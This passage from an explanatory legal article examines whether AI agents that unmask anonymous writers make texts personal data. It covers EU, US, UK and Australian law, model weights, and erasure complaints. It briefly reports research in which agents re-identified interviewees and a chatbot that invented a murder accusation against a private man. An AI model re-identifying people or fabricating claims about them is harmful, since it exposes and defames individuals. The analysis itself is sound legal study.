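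A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition in the guidelines, though it can add to technical protection. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports the objection that the Board departed from this position when it accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for Google click data that it described as highly unique. In the Board's letter about the data, its chair, Talus (2026), wrote that the measures belonged to a special legal setting and might not be enough to anonymise data elsewhere.

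### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write the relative approach into Article 4(1) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed wording, given in Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can.

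The proposal went further than the Court on one point, adding that information does not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that when a holder who cannot identify anyone makes data available to someone who can, the data indirectly becomes personal for that holder too. The difference would matter to a forum that sells its archive to a company with better tools for identifying people.

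The member states rejected the revised GDPR definition. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the Council, where national governments negotiate, had already removed it in a draft of 20 February 2026. The Council settled its position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White confirms in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A Council of the EU working paper describes a new Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text, giving legal weight to the phrase "means reasonably likely to be used".

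None of this is law yet. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, published by the Parliament, lists its industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible.

The argument over the definition of personal data is partly about trust in regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for dropping the relative test, and complains that authorities have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". In a joint opinion, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the Commission's text would narrow the definition too far. noyb's *AI* (2026), from a privacy group in Vienna, criticises a different part of the Council's position, which the group believes would create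 "massive loopholes" for AI companies.

### American and British tests

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and gives them two ways to de-identify data. California's consumer privacy law covers larger businesses. Britain kept the European definition after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a practical test.

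| Rule | When data no longer counts as identifying |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Nobody relevant has means reasonably likely to identify the person |
| HIPAA, safe harbor | The holder has removed 18 kinds of identifier and does not know that the rest could identify someone |
| HIPAA, expert determination | An expert finds the risk of identification "very small" and documents why |
| California | Nobody could reasonably use the data to infer information about a person or link it to them, and the business promises not to try |
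| UK, motivated intruder | A determined and competent person with ordinary public resources would fail to identify anyone |

The safe harbor works much better for tables than for prose. It requires removing names, all parts of a date except the year, and usually the last two digits of the ZIP code. Removing these details would have prevented the match between the Massachusetts hospital records and the voter list. But the safe harbor's list of identifiers does not mention jobs or hobbies. A clinical note about an optician who sings sea shanties in a choir could pass, unless the hospital knew that the description pointed to one person or somebody treated it as a "unique identifying characteristic", the catch-all at the end of the list. An expert, by contrast, has to consider what the expected recipient could do with other available information, and in 2026 that should include a search by an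 AI agent.

California's definition is unusually wide because it covers inference as well as linking, so data from which a model can guess a particular person's income may not qualify as deidentified. A business must also publicly commit to keeping the data deidentified and contractually bind anyone who receives it. However, the law excludes much of the information people have made public themselves, so it may not protect a post on an open forum. California separately prohibits anyone from re-identifying patient data that a hospital has de-identified under HIPAA, with exceptions such as testing whether the de-identification works.

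In the British motivated intruder test, the intruder starts with no prior knowledge, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask around, but has no hacking skills and commits no crime. D'Entremont and colleagues applied this approach to Google's search records. The test assumes that ordinary people lack a specialist's expertise, but Ko and colleagues' repeat of the Netflix attack weakens that assumption. An organisation that ran the test in 2022 would need to repeat it with an AI agent.

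### Whether a cheap agent changes what is "reasonably likely"

Recital 26 names cost, time and available technology as the factors, and an agent that costs a few dollars per target reduces the first two. The Court already regarded a manual search through 70 web pages as a proportionate effort, so it would be odd to reach a different conclusion when a program can do the same search in minutes. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification further. It says they may also make it easier to gather information scattered over many public sources, which used to be the expensive part. The EDPB thus comes close to stating officially that practical obscurity no longer protects people.

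But a low price per attempt does not make success likely, because the agent needs a page about the right person and many people have none. When Wen and Li ran an agent on Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, it found consistent matches for only 43 people. The low chance of success is a good argument that a single text is anonymous if its writer has no public presence. The argument is much weaker for a whole dataset, because the Board's draft requires the protection to work for everyone, and 43 exposed people would be enough to make the collection personal data.

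A better objection is that the matches may be too unreliable to identify anybody. The Board gives the example of an analyst who infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right, but identifies nobody because he cannot tell which one. The test on Google's records resembles that example, since most of the matches that Google could confirm or rule out were wrong, and the researchers needed Google to tell them which. But agents can often tell which of their matches are right. In Wen and Li's tests, the strongest models' confident answers had high precision. Precision therefore matters legally, and a method that names few people but abstains when it is likely to be wrong may do more to make data personal than one that guesses at everybody.

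A data holder can also argue that re-identification is not reasonably likely because it is illegal. The Board accepts that people can generally be assumed to obey the law, unless there is evidence that nobody monitors or enforces the ban, or that people have broken it in similar situations. A ban on re-identification is very hard to enforce against someone running an agent at home. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the ban would help to make the data anonymous and so remove the other protections of data protection law.

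The last objection is that if every detailed text is personal data, researchers will find it harder to share interviews, and courts will find it harder to publish rulings. That is a reason to change the rules or rely on the exceptions for research, but it doesn't affect whether identification is likely. Under the existing wording, the case for treating agents as a reasonably likely means of identification is stronger for detailed texts on the open web about people with some public record than for a text sent to one recipient under strict technical controls. That recipient may have no way to put the text into an agent.

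### Whether a model contains personal data

The same test applies to the weights of a language model, and the result determines whether people can demand changes to the model. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and records statistical relations between them, so the weights contain no entry about any person. It concluded that people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the system built around the model, and that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the model. It did not think extraction attacks changed this, given the effort they take.

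The EDPB disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, and that ordinary queries could produce such data, intentionally or not.

The experiments support parts of both positions. Luo and colleagues found that the prompt largely gave away most of the email addresses mGPT completed correctly, as one would expect if Hamburg were right. But GPT-2 reproduced private contact details, and several recent models can name people from a description without web search. A name that appears in neither the prompt nor any search result has to come from the weights, however they store it. Hamburg's argument about tokens does not rebut this, because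 the legal test is whether someone can get at the information, whatever its form.

The Board's 2026 guidelines distinguish information a model contains about a person from what can be guessed about them. The test compares a model built from the original data with one built the same way from that data without anything about the person. A conclusion about the person that both models support comes from general knowledge, while one that only the first supports depends on the person's data. In the guidelines' example, the statement that green is a popular colour lets a reader guess that Connor likes green, but it is not data about Connor.

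Differential privacy limits in advance the difference that this comparison measures. By that measure, a model that completes a work email address from a first name, a surname and an employer's domain holds no information about the owner, because it could do the same for someone who was not in its training data. It does hold information about a person if it produces their phone number only because the number was on one staff page. No developer could retrain a large model for every person who asks, so the Board also lets a holder show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

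### Erasure and accuracy

The GDPR requires anyone who holds personal data to keep it accurate. People can demand that a holder correct false data about them and, in certain circumstances, erase their data. Approximate unlearning cannot guarantee that data is erased from a model's weights, so developers tend to filter the model's output instead.

noyb has challenged this in complaints against OpenAI. The first, which it filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything about him. The second, in Norway in March 2025, concerned a private individual. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed this invention with his real home town and the number and sex of his children.

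By the time noyb filed the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false data might still be in the weights. The change to the product gave the man a practical remedy without a correction to the model or an order from a regulator.

If an agent wrongly names a colleague as the author of a post, that answer is personal data about the colleague, who can object to it as false under the right to accuracy. But the colleague has to find out about it first, and the answer may exist only in one user's chat. Defamation law has a similar gap. In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over an invented accusation of embezzlement, partly because the only person who had received it did not believe it.

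Some of the errors begin with the data developers collect. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July 2026, recommend that developers scrape reliable sources, record the date of the data, and check the data before training. Private companies often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal ground. Developers who do so must show that they have such an interest, that they need the personal data for it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. They can strengthen their case by excluding sites whose operators clearly oppose scraping. These steps could reduce what future models learn about private people, but they would not affect model weights that are already public.

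### Who answers for an unmasking

In Britain, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Defences cover crime prevention, court orders, journalism and research in the public interest. A separate defence protects people who test whether de-identification works, if they mean no harm and report what they find, within 72 hours where feasible. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the company published its interviews, so a British researcher who did the same would meet the reporting condition.

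Other countries mostly punish what someone does with a name. In December 2024, Australia created two doxxing offences, which cover publishing or distributing someone's personal data online in a way that a reasonable person would regard as menacing or harassing. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the target belongs to a group defined by a trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Working out a name in private is not an offence under these provisions. Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, including misuse of information.

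American state laws on publishing someone's personal details vary. California makes it a crime to distribute them electronically with the intent to make the person fear for their safety and to have others harass or injure them. Illinois lets victims sue anyone who publishes their details to harm or harass them, if harm results. These laws require proof of intent partly because the US Constitution protects the publication of much true information. They would apply to someone who posts a forum user's name and address so that others will harass the user, but probably not to someone who reveals the name out of curiosity.

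In Europe, the GDPR may not apply to an individual user, because it exempts "purely personal or household" activity. The Court of Justice held in 2003, in a case about a web page on parish volunteers, that the exemption does not cover putting information about people on the open internet. A user who asks an agent for a name and tells nobody is therefore probably exempt, but a user who posts the name on the open internet is not.

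According to Recital 18, the GDPR's exemption for personal or household activity does not cover companies that provide the means for it, so an agent's developer may still have duties when its user has none. How far those duties go depends on whether the developer decides why and how the agent processes personal data or only follows a customer's instructions. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held a search engine responsible for the results it lists under a person's name, even though users choose what to search for. Arguably, an agent that searches, compares candidates and writes the answer plays a larger part than a search engine that lists links. A developer would reply that it only supplies a general tool and that the user asked the question.

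A publisher can be liable without naming anyone or intending that anyone should find the name, as the €50,000 award shows. The lower court found that, apart from the size of the grant, the identifying details were unnecessary to inform the public. Publishers who remove names but leave in such details cannot rely on the fact that a third party did the unmasking. (Consent may change this, which is why the dispute over what Anthropic's interviewees had agreed to matters.)

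### An optician's post and three kinds of reader

Suppose the optician, who works in Leeds, writes on a forum under a made-up name that their shop sells scratched lenses as new. The shop's owner gives an agent the post and the account's earlier remarks, and the agent names the optician.

The post was personal data before the agent started, because it expresses an opinion, which relates to its author, and the earlier remarks made the author identifiable with little effort. The household exemption does not apply to the owner, who is acting for a business. The owner needs a legal ground for the search and would probably have to rely on legitimate interests. That ground might cover an investigation into theft, but retaliation for a complaint would be very hard to justify. The owner would also normally have to inform the optician about the data collected within a month.

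It is less clear whether the owner committed the section 171 offence, because that depends on whether a made-up username counts as de-identification and on who carried it out. The forum publishes posts without the email addresses behind them, which could fit the section's wording. But the optician chose the username, and the section seems to have been written for datasets from which an organisation has removed names.

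A bored stranger using the agent would probably be covered by the household exemption in British data protection law for as long as they kept the name to themselves. If they posted it, the law would apply to them. In Australia, the same post would be a crime only if it was menacing or harassing, and in Illinois the optician would have to prove both intent and harm.

Suppose a reader's agent names the wrong person, a colleague who also sings. The colleague can demand a correction from the reader or the developer, where data protection law binds them, and may sue for defamation if the reader repeats the claim. Section 171 would probably not apply, because no one has traced the post to its author.

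Because the forum holds the optician's email address, the posts are personal data when the forum holds them, and the optician can ask it to delete them even though it did not unmask anyone. If the forum had sold its archive to an AI company as anonymous data, it would have been wrong to call the data anonymous. The agent's developer may have to stop it from naming the optician in response to similar requests, although a description of the optician's job and employer would be almost as revealing.

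The owner could also have gone to court, which would have been slower. English courts can order a website to reveal who is behind an account if there is an arguable case of wrongdoing and disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Many American courts require an attempt to notify the anonymous writer and some evidence for the claim before they allow a similar request. Because the owner used the agent instead, no judge weighed the optician's reasons for staying anonymous, and the optician had no chance to object.
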